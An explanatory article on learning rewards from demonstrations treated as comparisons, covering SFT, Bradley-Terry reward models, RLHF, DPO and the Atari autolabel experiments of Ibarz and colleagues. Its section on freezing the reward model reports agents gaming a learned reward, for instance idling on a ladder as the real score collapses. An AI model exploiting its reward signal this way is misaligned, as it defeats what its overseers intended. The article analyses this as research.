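# Treating demonstrations as comparisons against the learner's own behavior

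## Demonstrations, comparisons and learned rewards

Treating demonstrations as comparisons is a way of training AI systems on examples of expert behavior. For example, a professional writer and a language model might each respond to a sample prompt from *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) that asks for a short story in which a bear visits the beach, befriends a seal and goes home. A program then stores the two stories as a pair and labels the writer's as better based only on who wrote each one, without anyone comparing the stories. The model then trains on many such pairs.

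The writer is the demonstrator, and the finished story is a demonstration. The model in training is the learner, and each attempt sampled from it is a rollout. In a video game or a robot task, demonstrations and rollouts are trajectories, meaning sequences of observations and actions. An automatic comparison is a pair that a program assembles from a demonstration and a rollout, marking the demonstration as better. A human comparison is a pair that a person has ranked. The idea of treating demonstrations as comparisons predates chatbots. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) tried it on game-playing agents in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*.

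Automatic comparisons borrow their raw material from one established training method and their mathematics from another.

### Copying the demonstrator

The obvious way to use a demonstration is to copy it. For each situation the demonstrator faced, the learner is trained to give a high probability to the action the demonstrator took. This is called behavioral cloning in games and robotics, and supervised fine-tuning (SFT) for language models.

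Write $x$ for a prompt and $y$ for a response. Write $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ for the probability that the learner, with adjustable parameters $\theta$, produces $y$ when given $x$. The letter $\pi$ stands for "policy", the field's word for any rule that turns situations into behavior. SFT minimizes the loss

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}_E}\left[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right],$$

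where $\mathcal{D}_E$ is the set of demonstrations and $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over it. A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, so the log-probability of a whole response is the sum over its tokens. A token to which the learner gave probability 0.5 adds 0.69 to the loss, and a token at 0.05 adds 3.0. Most of the pressure therefore falls on the places where the demonstrator wrote something the learner would not have.

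Ouyang and colleagues used this method as the first stage in building InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model from OpenAI. They hired about 40 contractors, gathered demonstrations for roughly 13,000 prompts and fine-tuned the language model GPT-3 on them. The loss on held-out examples showed overfitting after one pass through the data, but they ran sixteen passes because further training kept improving people's ratings of the answers. The copying loss was therefore a fairly loose guide to what people wanted, even at this stage.

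Imitation also limits how well the learner can perform. Ibarz and colleagues note that a learner that imitates well can match the human but cannot significantly exceed them, and that the human has to be able to do the task in the first place. Another limitation is that SFT never shows the learner a bad answer. Because probabilities sum to one, making the demonstrated response more likely must make some other responses less likely, but the loss does not specify which. If the learner has a habit of ending every story with a moral, SFT weakens the habit only indirectly, by making other endings more likely.

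### Scoring behavior from comparisons

The other common kind of human data is a comparison between attempts at the same task. For InstructGPT's second stage, labelers ranked four to nine model responses to each of about 33,000 training prompts, which gave 6 to 36 pairs per prompt. The researchers used these rankings to fit a reward model, a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and outputs a number, $r(x,y)$, meant to be higher for responses people like better.

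People supply rankings, while the network has to output scores, so something has to connect the two. The standard choice is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical assumption from 1952 that works much like Elo ratings in chess. It takes the chance that a person prefers response $y_1$ to response $y_2$ to be

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big),$$

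where $\succ$ means "is preferred to" and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Call the preferred response in a pair $y_w$ (for "win") and the other $y_l$ (for "loss"), and let $\mathcal{D}$ be the set of ranked pairs. The reward model trains to minimize the cross-entropy between its predictions and the labels:

$$\mathcal{L}_R(r) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)\right].$$

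Suppose the reward model gives bear story A a score of 2.0 and bear story B a score of 0.5. The gap is 1.5, and $\sigma(1.5)$ is about 0.82, so the model predicts that A wins 82% of the time. If the labeler picked A, the loss on this pair is $-\log 0.82$, or 0.20, and training widens the gap slightly. If the labeler picked B, the loss is $-\log 0.18$, or 1.70, and training narrows the gap, with a gradient about four and a half times as large. Two equal scores would give a loss of 0.69 whichever story won.

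The formula uses only the difference between two scores, so adding 100 to every score changes nothing, and a reward model has no natural zero. Ouyang and colleagues had to choose one, so they shifted the scores to make the labelers' demonstrations average zero. The comparison data is also only relative. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who works on this kind of training, points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the chosen answer in a pair is often only better than the alternatives shown, so both answers may be wrong.

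Human rankings are noisy as well. InstructGPT's labelers agreed with one another about 73% of the time. The Bradley-Terry model handles this noise reasonably well because it treats each label as a weighted coin flip. If 73 people in 100 prefer A to B, the fitted reward gap is near 1.0, and if they split evenly, it is zero.

### Training the learner on the score

With a reward model in hand, the learner can practice: it writes a response, receives a score and shifts toward whatever scores well. Taken literally, this goes wrong. The reward model has seen only certain kinds of text, and its scores are unreliable on anything far from them. Designers therefore add a penalty for drifting away from a fixed copy of the model, the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, which is usually the model as it stood after SFT. The objective becomes

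$$\max_{\pi}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\; y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\left[\,r(x,y) - \lambda \log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right].$$

Here the prompts $x$ come from the dataset and the responses $y$ come from the learner itself. The average of the log ratio is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ to $\pi$, which measures how far apart the two probability distributions are and is zero only when they match. The positive number $\lambda$ controls how strongly the learner is penalized for drifting from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The penalty also discourages the learner from collapsing onto one high-scoring answer.

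Ouyang and colleagues optimized an objective of this form with reinforcement learning, using trial and error to raise the model's score. Labelers preferred the resulting model to the model trained only to copy demonstrations, and preferred the latter to plain GPT-3.

The objective also has an exact solution, and much of what follows in this field depends on it. For a single prompt, some rearranging turns the quantity to maximize into

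$$-\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*\big) + \lambda \log Z(x), \qquad \text{with} \quad \pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\lambda}.$$

$Z(x)$ is the sum of $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\lambda}$ over all possible responses, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to one. It does not depend on $\pi$, so the learner does best when the KL term is zero, which happens only at $\pi = \pi^*$. The ideal policy is therefore the reference model with the probability of each response reweighted by $e^{r(x,y)/\lambda}$.

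In a simplified case, the two earlier stories, A and B, are the only possible responses. The reference model produces A with probability 0.2 and B with probability 0.8, and their rewards are still 2.0 and 0.5. The new policy produces A 53% of the time with $\lambda = 1$, 83% with $\lambda = 0.5$, and 25% with $\lambda = 5$, which is barely above the reference model's 20%.

### Skipping the reward model

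Nobody can compute $Z(x)$ for a real language model, since the sum runs over every possible text. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way around it. They solved the formula above for the reward:

$$r(x,y) = \lambda \log \frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \lambda \log Z(x).$$

Bradley-Terry uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and $\lambda \log Z(x)$ is the same in both, so it cancels. For the two stories, with $\lambda = 1$, the log ratio is $\log(0.53/0.2)$, about 0.97, for A and $\log(0.47/0.8)$, about −0.53, for B. The difference is 1.5, which equals the gap in reward.

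So the model's own probabilities, measured against the reference, can stand in for a reward model. Put the learner $\pi_\theta$ in place of $\pi^*$, drop the term that cancels, and what remains is the reward that the learner's probabilities imply:

$$\hat r_\theta(x,y) = \lambda\,\big(\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big).$$

Insert this implied reward into the cross-entropy loss, and out comes the loss for direct preference optimization, or DPO. For one ranked pair, it is

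$$-\log\sigma(g_\theta), \qquad \text{where} \quad g_\theta = \hat r_\theta(x,y_w) - \hat r_\theta(x,y_l),$$

and training minimizes its average over all the pairs in $\mathcal{D}$.

(Rafailov and colleagues write $\beta$ for $\lambda$.) Training needs ranked pairs and ordinary gradient descent, without a separate scoring network or trial and error. At the start the learner equals the reference, so both implied rewards are zero and every pair has a loss of 0.69. Each update raises the log-probability of the winner and lowers that of the loser. The size of the update depends on how badly the implied rewards order the pair. In Rafailov and colleagues' experiments, removing this weighting could make the model degenerate.

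The DPO loss treats a pair the same way whether a careful human or a program ranked it.

### What the data costs

The usual argument for comparisons over demonstrations is that judging is easier than writing. Lambert says that people and AI models find it far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to produce a good one. *Balancing the Budget* (Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter, 2025) gives a rough sense of the difference in cost. When GPT-4o annotated grade-school math problems, a demonstration cost 0.23 cents and a preference 0.11 cents.

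Human judgments cost much more than that, though estimates vary. In *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026), which tries to simulate how particular people judge answers, 21 evaluators took just under a minute per judgment. The trained annotators for *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which builds reward models, took 10 seconds to 5 minutes per pair, at an estimated cost of 10 to 70 cents. In *Human or Synthetic?*, Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) use a figure of $1.30, which is one earlier project's labor bill divided by its number of samples.

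Comparisons also yield little information. A choice between two options carries at most one bit, so a labeler who makes one every ten seconds supplies at most 360 bits an hour. Ibarz and colleagues complained of this in 2018, putting the rate at a few hundred bits per person per hour. The data also becomes less useful as the model changes. Lambert explains that comparisons work best when the responses come from the model being trained or a closely related one, since different models tend to respond differently. A team that buys human comparisons may wait weeks for delivery while its model keeps changing, and a $500,000 contract is considered small.

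Demonstrations and comparisons teach different things, so cost alone can't settle the choice between them. Raghavendra and colleagues ran more than a thousand fine-tuning runs to find the best way to split a fixed number of examples between demonstrations for SFT and comparisons for preference training. Below 1,000 examples, demonstrations alone did best. Above that, the better mixes leaned toward comparisons. On three of the four tasks, 5,000 examples with a quarter of them demonstrations did about as well as 20,000 with three quarters. Dropping demonstrations altogether hurt performance, most clearly in math. After 10,000 comparisons and no demonstrations, an 8-billion-parameter model still did not reliably lay out its reasoning in the required format. Replacing a tenth of the comparisons with demonstrations, and training on those first, fixed this. Comparisons seem to work well for choosing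 among things a model already does but poorly for introducing something it hardly ever does.

Demonstrations have become easier to get than comparisons. Another chapter of *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reports that, except on the hardest reasoning problems, stronger models now write better example answers at scale than most people can. The leading labs still guard their human preference data as a competitive advantage. A developer can replace the human judge with an AI one, at a cost that Banerjee and colleagues put at one to two cents a pair. In their tests, AI-judged pairs did at least as well as human-judged ones when the budgets were equal, though an AI judge also graded the results.

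Automatic comparisons need no judge, because every demonstration is assumed to be better than the learner's own rollouts. The demonstrations already exist, and producing rollouts takes only computing time. Shaikh, Lam and colleagues (2024), who fit models to one person's writing in *Aligning Language Models with Demonstrated Feedback*, describe the result as "an unbounded preference dataset given only a few demonstrations." Ten demonstrations with ten rollouts each make a hundred ranked pairs. After an update, the learner can write a hundred new rollouts for a hundred new pairs, so the losing responses always come from a recent version of the model. Self-play fine-tuning uses the same method on thousands of demonstrations at once. In both cases, the set of demonstrations stays fixed however large the ranking data grows, so a thousand pairs built from ten demonstrations contain only ten different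 winners.

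## How a demonstration becomes a labeled comparison

Automatic comparisons seem to have entered deep learning as an optional part of the Atari work of Ibarz and colleagues, which aimed to train agents to play Atari games without showing them the score. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) had already done this with comparisons alone. A person watched two clips of the agent's play, each one to two seconds long, and picked the better one, and these choices trained the agent's reward model. The weakness was that both clips came from the agent. If it never left the first room of a maze, the person only compared clips of that room.

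Ibarz and colleagues therefore added recordings of an expert. The agent learned to imitate the expert from them before it started playing, and it kept practicing on them throughout training. In some runs, a program also turned the recordings into ranked pairs, which the paper calls autolabels.

### Building the pairs

An expert game tester played each game three to nine times. Hester, Vecerik and colleagues had used the same recordings to train an agent called DQfD in *Deep Q-learning from Demonstrations* (2017), and Ibarz and colleagues reused both the recordings and the agent. DQfD acts about 15 times a second, and at that rate the recordings run from about 12 minutes for Breakout to 84 minutes for Q\*bert.

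The procedure starts by cloning the demonstrator. For each action $a$ that DQfD could take in a situation $s$, a neural network estimates how much reward will follow. This estimate is $Q(s,a)$, and the agent nearly always takes the action with the highest one. To make it copy the expert, training adds the loss

$$J_E(Q) = \max_{a}\big[Q(s,a) + \ell(a_E,a)\big] - Q(s,a_E),$$

where $a_E$ is the action the demonstrator took. The margin $\ell(a_E,a)$ is zero for that action and 1 for every other. Suppose the demonstrator moved left, and the estimates are 2.0 for left, 1.5 for right and less than that for everything else. With the margin added, right counts as 2.5, so the loss is 0.5. It falls to zero once left leads every other action by at least 1.

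The clone then plays the game, and the program records its play. The program randomly draws 500 pairs of clips from this recording, each clip 25 steps, or about 1.7 seconds, long. For each pair, an annotator marks one clip as better, marks the two as equal, or discards the pair as impossible to compare.

The 500 judged pairs contain 1,000 clips of the clone. The program pairs each clip with a random 25-step clip from the demonstrations and marks the demonstration as preferred, which produces 1,000 automatic comparisons. A person would have needed 80 minutes to judge them at 750 labels an hour, the pace Ibarz and colleagues assumed.

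The program does not match the two clips. In Pong, the clone's clip might show a clean return while the demonstrator's shows someone waiting for the ball, and the program would still label the demonstrator's clip as better. A label can therefore be wrong about a particular pair even when the demonstrator is the better player overall.

The reward model trains on all the pairs together, drawn from one buffer. Each observation $o$ is a stack of four grayscale screens with the game score blacked out, and the model outputs a reward $\hat r(o)$ for it. The rewards are summed over each clip, and the Bradley-Terry model converts the difference between two clips' totals into the probability $P$ that one is preferred to the other. Small differences in reward add up over a clip. If the reward is 0.05 higher per step for the demonstrator's screens than for the clone's, the totals differ by 1.25 over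 25 steps, and the predicted probability that the demonstration is preferred is 78%.

Ibarz and colleagues assumed that an annotator answers at random one time in ten, so they replaced $P$ in the loss with $0.9P + 0.05$. They meant this to allow for human mistakes, but it also applies to the automatic pairs, which are in the same buffer. Under the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss, a label has the most influence on the reward model when the model is most confident that the label is wrong. With the allowance, the loss on a single pair can't exceed 3.0, and the label's influence fades toward zero as that confidence grows, so an absurd pair can have almost no effect on a reward model with enough other evidence.

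After 50,000 batches of reward-model training, the agent goes through the demonstrations again, this time with rewards from the reward model. It then starts practicing, for 500 rounds of 100,000 steps each. After each round, the annotator judges new pairs of clips from the agent's latest play, and the reward model trains further. The program makes no further automatic comparisons.

Over the full schedule, the annotator judges 6,800 pairs, 500 before practice and 6,300 during it. The 1,000 automatic pairs therefore fall from two thirds of the buffer at the start to about an eighth at the end. The annotator judges pairs most often in the early rounds, so judged pairs equal the automatic pairs in number after roughly one million of the 50 million steps.

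### Nine games and a simulated annotator

Six of the nine games were the usual ones for this kind of research: Beamrider, Breakout, Enduro, Pong, Q\*bert and Seaquest. Ibarz and colleagues added Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye because an agent exploring at random rarely scores in them.

The experiments compared four setups. One agent only imitated the demonstrations, and another learned only from judged comparisons. A third used both, and a fourth added the automatic comparisons. Each setup ran three times per game. All except pure imitation also ran with a half, a quarter and a sixth of the labels, and the number of automatic comparisons shrank in proportion.

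In most runs the annotator was a program that could see the game's real score and preferred whichever clip earned more points. This made it easy to run many experiments, but the feedback was unusually clean. Ibarz and colleagues also hired people to judge clips in the third setup, with one run per game on the full schedule. Their labels worked better than the program's only in Beamrider, and clearly worse in Breakout, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge. They mislabeled 5% to 10% of pairs, and they sometimes judged clips by something other than points. In Pong and Breakout they cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring. In Montezuma's Revenge they punished deaths, which didn't lower the real score, and the agent became passive. No run combined automatic comparisons with human ones, so the results for automatic labels all depend on an annotator with access to the real score.

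With that annotator, automatic labels raised scores in Private Eye, Hero and Montezuma's Revenge, lowered them in Breakout, and made no significant difference in most of the other games.

Ibarz and colleagues connect the gains to the difficulty of exploring those three games. The annotator's ties probably contributed too. In Private Eye and Montezuma's Revenge, most short clips contain no points, so the simulated annotator often compared two zeros and called them equal. Christiano and colleagues had noted that ties are informative as long as they aren't too common. Here they were very common, and a tie only trains the reward model to score two clips alike. An automatic pair always has a preferred clip, so it can train the model to score the places an expert visits above the places where a clone gets stuck, long before either earns a point.

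The effect is largest in Private Eye, where adding judged comparisons to the demonstrations made the agent much worse than plain imitation unless the automatic labels were also included.

The best way to play Breakout is to knock a tunnel through one side of the wall, so that the ball bounces behind it and clears bricks from above. The demonstrator never did this, and the automatic labels favored screens from ordinary play, which would explain the harm in this game. But the evidence is thin, because there were only three runs and scores varied a lot between them depending on whether the agent happened to discover the tunnel.

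The table shows the demonstrator's scores beside those of agents trained on all 6,800 judged pairs. All the figures come from Ibarz and colleagues, whose comparison of agents without demonstrations covered only the six usual games.

| Game | Demonstrator, average | Demonstrator, best | Agent without demonstrations | Agent with demonstrations and automatic labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | −8 | 0 | 19 | 19 |
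| Breakout | 38 | 79 | 100 | 85 |
| Enduro | 641 | 803 | 1,600 | 1,200 |
| Beamrider | 16,204 | 19,844 | 3,000 | 4,100 |
| Q\*bert | 89,210 | 99,450 | 5,800 | 14,000 |
| Seaquest | 74,374 | 101,120 | 1,000 | 500 |
| Hero | 71,023 | 99,320 | – | 35,000 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 33,220 | 34,900 | – | 3,000 |
| Private Eye | 72,415 | 74,456 | – | 52,000 |

Ibarz and colleagues say that their agents were superhuman in two games, Pong and Enduro. Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019), in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, count three, because a score of 85 in Breakout is slightly above the demonstrator's best. The Breakout scores were noisy, so the difference matters little.

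In the other six games the agent fell well short of the expert, and in Montezuma's Revenge it reached only 9% of the expert's average. Most of that gap comes from the agent rather than the learned reward, since Hester and colleagues' version of DQfD, which trained on the game's real score, reached only 4,640 in Montezuma's Revenge. The learned reward mattered more in Hero, where DQfD scored 106,000 with the real score and 35,000 with the learned reward, and in Seaquest, where it scored 12,400 and 500. In Seaquest the agent never learned to bring its submarine up for air, because the penalty for ending a game was smaller than the reward from the extra time spent shooting.

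This comparison puts the learned reward at a disadvantage, because Hester and colleagues' agent saw the real score at every step, while the judged clips covered less than 1% of the other agent's behavior.

### How an agent passes a weak demonstrator

The agent ended up winning at Pong by 19 points, even though a thousand training labels favored a player who lost by eight on average. Why didn't those labels hold the agent back?

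The automatic labels were mostly true when the program made them, even with a weak demonstrator, largely because they ranked the demonstrator above an early clone that played terribly. Hester and colleagues trained pure imitators on the same recordings, with a somewhat different copying loss, and the imitators scored below the demonstrator in all 42 games tested. They lost at Pong by 20.4 points on average, which is close to the worst possible result. They scored 3.5 in Breakout, where the demonstrator averaged 38, and 135 in Enduro, where the demonstrator averaged 641. Once the agent had improved, the program added no new pairs ranking the demonstrator above it.

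The annotator's comparisons also came to outnumber the automatic ones by almost seven to one, and they covered the agent's new behavior as it improved. When the agent found a way to score that the demonstrator had never used, the annotator could prefer it over the agent's weaker play. The old automatic labels stayed in the buffer, but they covered screens from the clone's bad games, which the improved agent rarely saw.

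This account fits the scores but has not been tested directly. Ibarz and colleagues report no runs that renewed the automatic labels as the agent improved, and none that trained the reward model on automatic labels alone. Generative adversarial imitation, an older method that they call closely related, does renew the comparison throughout training. *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings* (Brown, Ek and Mullins, 2025) does too, ranking demonstrations above all of the agent's current and future behavior. Its demonstrators were agents trained on the true reward, which left less room for the learner to surpass them.

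In Enduro, a racing game, the agent beat the demonstrator in every setup, but it scored lower with demonstrations (1,200) than without them (1,600). Automatic labels made no significant difference in this game, so the harm must have come mainly from the other uses of the recordings. The most likely cause is the copying loss, $J_E$, which stays on throughout training and keeps pushing the demonstrator's action above the alternatives, however good the agent gets. Brown and colleagues also cite this loss as the reason some agents end up far below their demonstrators.

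Rohin Shah wrote in the Alignment Newsletter that when demonstrations and comparisons conflict, this method favors the demonstrations, even if the comparisons are more accurate. Shah found this somewhat surprising, since people are probably more reliable at judging play than at playing. Shah proposed using the demonstrations as much as possible, but detecting conflicts and following the comparisons in those cases.

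Ibarz and colleagues had tried a cruder method, phasing out the copying loss as training went on. Scores in Enduro rose, as they had hoped, but scores in Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye fell. The expert was far ahead in those two games, so the agent still needed to learn from it. A fixed schedule can't suit both kinds of game because it doesn't depend on whether the agent or the expert is currently better.

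### Freezing the reward model

Ibarz and colleagues tested how well a finished reward model could train a new agent. They took the reward model from the best run of each game, froze it, and trained another agent on it from scratch. The new agent did not do significantly better in any game than agents whose reward model had kept learning alongside them, and it did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. The reward model's scores rose during training while the real score collapsed.

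*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) describes two examples of this kind of failure. In Montezuma's Revenge, the agent has to cross a ladder to get a key, but it climbed to the top rung and stayed there. In Private Eye, a detective game, it paced left and right under a window where a suspect was hiding, and sometimes jumped and missed.

Their explanation for the ladder is that people prefer clips in which something good is about to happen, so a reward model learns to reward the approach as well as the prize. An agent can collect the prize only once, but it can stand on the ladder forever. This explanation is reasonable for human judges but works less well for the simulated annotator, which counted only the points inside a clip. Ibarz and colleagues point to timing instead. Their reward models tracked the real score well over 1,000 steps but more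 loosely over 25. Because one label covers a whole clip, credit for picking up the key can easily spread to the screens just before it, which show the agent on the ladder.

Either way, the exploit survived because nobody corrected it. When the annotator keeps working during training, clips of an agent idling on a ladder soon appear among the pairs to judge, and the annotator prefers clips of an agent scoring points. Ibarz and colleagues found lasting exploitation only with frozen reward models, although scores sometimes dipped temporarily in ordinary training, especially when labels were noisy. The automatic labels could not have corrected the exploit, because the program made them before the agent began to practice and so none of them showed an exploit that the agent would later discover.

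The plot of the two diverging scores reappeared the same year in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), a research agenda for training AI systems on learned rewards. The agenda uses the plot as its example of "reward gaming", in which an agent exploits a mistake in its reward function. It calls the question of whether such gaming can be avoided in practice "possibly the greatest weakness of reward modeling."

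### Two more things that went wrong

Ibarz and colleagues also tried asking the annotator to compare two clips that both came from the demonstrations. They wanted to teach the reward model about parts of the game that the agent had not reached yet. The extra comparisons made no difference to performance, and they don't say why.

The other problem came from an accidental mismatch between the demonstrations and the agent's own games. The researchers had blacked out the score on every screen so that neither network could use it, but at one point the black patch was in a slightly different place in the demonstrations. A person would hardly notice the difference, but the agent's scores fell to zero in the games that depended most on demonstrations. Adding noise and regularization to make the agent less sensitive to such differences only hurt performance.

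In that accident, the agent had learned to act on one kind of screen and then faced another. Training on automatic comparisons pushes a reward model more directly to detect such a difference. If the black patch sits a few pixels lower in all the demonstrations, and the demonstrations always win, a network can get all 1,000 labels right from the position of the patch, without learning anything about the game.

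## What the label assumes

The black patch could pass for skill because an automatic label records only which clip came from the demonstrator. Training treats that record as a judgment of quality, which is correct only if all of the following hold:

1. The demonstrator does better than the learner on average.
2. This particular demonstration is better than this particular rollout.
3. If the program cuts both into clips, this clip is better than that clip.
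4. One of the two really is better, so the pair is not a tie.
5. Both were attempts at the same task, under the same conditions.
6. What separates them is quality, and not style, length or the camera.

Arguments for the method tend to support only the claim about averages. Shaikh and colleagues, for example, define the expert as the policy with the highest possible expected reward, so it follows by definition that no learner can do better on average. They then apply this ranking to single responses. They acknowledge that the comparisons are "derived from policies instead of individual examples" but reply that such comparisons have worked before.

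### Better on average, worse this time

How often a true claim about averages produces a false label depends on how much each side's work varies. Take an invented example, with numbers from no published experiment. The demonstrator's scores follow a bell curve with mean 70 and standard deviation 10, and the learner's follow one with mean 60 and the same spread. If a program pairs their attempts at random, the gap between the two scores has mean 10 and standard deviation $\sqrt{10^2+10^2}$, or about 14.1. The label is wrong whenever the gap falls below zero:

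$$P(\text{wrong label}) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{60-70}{14.1}\right) \approx 0.24,$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $z$. So 24% of the labels are wrong, even though the demonstrator is clearly better. If the learner improves to a mean of 70, half of them are wrong, and at a mean of 80, 76% are.

The program writes the same labels in all three cases. As the learner improved, human annotators would start to prefer its attempts, and their split votes would show that the two sides were close. Automatic labels are unanimous, so they don't reveal the error rate.

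The labels are also least reliable on the attempts that the learner most needs to repeat. When the learner's mean score is still 60, a poor rollout that scores 50 gets a wrong label only 2% of the time. An exceptional rollout that scores 80 beats 84% of the demonstrations, but the program ranks it below all of them.

When scores are lopsided, the demonstrator can even have the higher average and still produce the worse attempt in most pairs. A demonstrator who tries something difficult, scoring 100 four times in ten and 0 otherwise, averages 40. A cautious learner that always scores 30 does better in 60% of pairs.

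A real demonstrator's scores can vary widely. The expert in Ibarz and colleagues' Atari work scored between 17 and 79 in nine games of Breakout, and between 35,155 and 99,320 in five games of Hero. In Montezuma's Revenge the range was only 32,300 to 34,900. A learner would have to be nearly as good as the expert there to win any comparison of whole games, whereas in Breakout half the expert's average score would beat the expert's worst game.

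### Short clips and ties

Cutting attempts into clips adds another problem. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the demonstrator scores a point about once every 100 steps and the learner once every 200, with points coming at random times. In a pair of 25-step clips, the demonstrator's clip contains more points only 20% of the time. The learner's contains more 9% of the time, and the other 71% of pairs are ties, nearly all zero to zero. The program labels every tie as a win for the demonstrator. With clips of 1,000 steps, the demonstrator would be ahead in about 88% of pairs.

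Whether these false wins do harm depends on what "better" means. The labels are wrong if it means scoring more points within the clip, but if it means being in a good position, an expert's scoreless clip may well be better, because the player may be on the way to a key. The Atari gains in games with rare rewards suggest that such labels can help, although the program gives the same label to a clip of an expert doing nothing useful.

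When a label marks one of two clips as better, training with the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss pushes their rewards apart, however large the gap already is. LEOPARD, a 2025 algorithm by Brown and colleagues, ranks every good demonstration strictly above every rollout. They prove that once the ranking loss is below $\log 2$, about 0.69, the reward function agrees with every ranking in the data. That guarantee is useful if the rankings are true, but it also means that the reward function agrees with any false rankings in the data.

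LEOPARD can learn from demonstrations of failure, which it normally ranks below the agent's rollouts. This ranking can be false in Cliff Walking, a grid game with an edge to fall off, because the agent's rollouts can easily be as bad as the failures. For that game, the researchers dropped the ranking and placed the failures only below the good demonstrations.

### Differences other than quality

A demonstration and a language model's rollout usually answer the same prompt, but the conditions may differ. A person writing an email may know the recipient, while the model has only the prompt. The two texts also differ in many ways at once. If a writer's stories run to 300 words and the model's to 600, a reward for brevity alone fits every label. Learning to match the writer's length isn't always a mistake, since someone who wants a model to write in their own voice would count length and style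 as part of quality.

*Task-Relevant Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Żołna, Reed and colleagues, 2019) shows what can go wrong with generative adversarial imitation. In this method, a network called a discriminator learns to tell the expert's observations from the agent's, and the agent earns reward for observations that the discriminator classifies as the expert's. With 100 human demonstrations per task, a simulated robot arm learned to lift a block, but the standard method failed when the researchers added two irrelevant blocks to the scene. Giving the gripper a different color in the demonstrations also hurt performance, even in a strengthened version of the method.

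*SeMAIL* (2023) describes a more extreme case, in which the expert and the agent performed the same running task in front of different video backgrounds. An older method's discriminator gave the agent's behavior almost no chance of being the expert's, so the agent received hardly any useful reward.

This problem grows as the learner improves. At first, the discriminator can recognize the agent by its clumsy movements. Once the agent moves like the expert, only irrelevant differences remain, and the discriminator comes to depend on them. Żołna and colleagues countered this with the opening frames of each episode, in which neither the expert nor the agent has done much yet. A discriminator can only tell those frames apart by irrelevant features, so they trained it not to distinguish them. They also ended the agent's episodes early so that successful behavior rarely appeared among the examples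 labeled as non-expert. With both changes, the agent reached expert level on four manipulation tasks.

Cutting episodes short is a way of avoiding false labels. Xu and Denil (2019), in *Positive-Unlabeled Reward Learning*, change the labels instead. They argue that rollouts are a mixture of successes and failures, so a program should treat them as unlabeled. Write $\eta$ for the share of rollouts that succeed, and $R^0$ for the average loss from classifying a group of examples as failures. The loss on the true failures then follows from data the program has:

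$$(1-\eta)\,R^0(\text{failures}) = R^0(\text{rollouts}) - \eta\,R^0(\text{demonstrations}).$$

The program treats all the rollouts as failures, then uses the demonstrations to estimate what the successes among them would have contributed and subtracts it. This beat a robust version of adversarial imitation by a large margin. But the method must be given $\eta$, which rises as the learner improves, and the subtraction is accurate only if the learner's successes look like the demonstrator's.

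### A choice the demonstrator never made

There is a principled reason to read a demonstration as a kind of comparison. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, treat many types of human feedback as a choice from a set of options, which may be implicit. When a person picks one of two trajectories, the set is those two. When a person gives a demonstration $\xi_D$, the set is $\Xi$, all the trajectories they could have demonstrated, and the probability of the choice is

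$$P(\xi_D \mid r, \Xi) = \frac{e^{\beta r(\xi_D)}}{\sum_{\xi \in \Xi} e^{\beta r(\xi)}}.$$

The number $\beta$ measures how reliably the person chooses options with high reward. With two options and $\beta = 1$, the choice model is the Bradley-Terry model.

How often a person picks the best behavior depends heavily on the size of the set they choose from. Suppose one behavior has a reward of 3 and a hundred others have a reward of 0. A person with $\beta = 1$ picks the best behavior 95% of the time when choosing between it and one of the others, but only 17% of the time when choosing from all 101. A demonstration from a fallible person is therefore weaker evidence against any one alternative than a direct comparison.

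An automatic comparison replaces the full set of possible behaviors with two options, the demonstration and a rollout. This is mainly for convenience, because nobody can compute a sum over all possible behaviors in a complex task. If the demonstrator chose the best possible behavior, the replacement introduces no errors, since that behavior is at least as good as any rollout. But the demonstrator never saw or rejected the rollout, and may not have been able to produce it. The Breakout expert who never tunneled behind the wall may not have thought of it.

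Jeon and colleagues also discuss feedback in which a person improves a robot's trajectory. The resulting pair looks just like an automatic comparison, but here the person has seen the robot's attempt and deliberately changed it.

Narrowing the set of alternatives also discards information. In one illustration, a robot crosses a grid with a rug in it. Comparing two paths that both end at the goal can teach the robot to avoid the rug, but not that the goal is worth reaching. A demonstration can teach it both, because the person could have stopped somewhere else. Similarly, an automatic comparison can only teach a reward model about differences between the demonstration and the rollout. Once the learner reliably reaches the goal, new pairs contain no evidence that reaching it is good.

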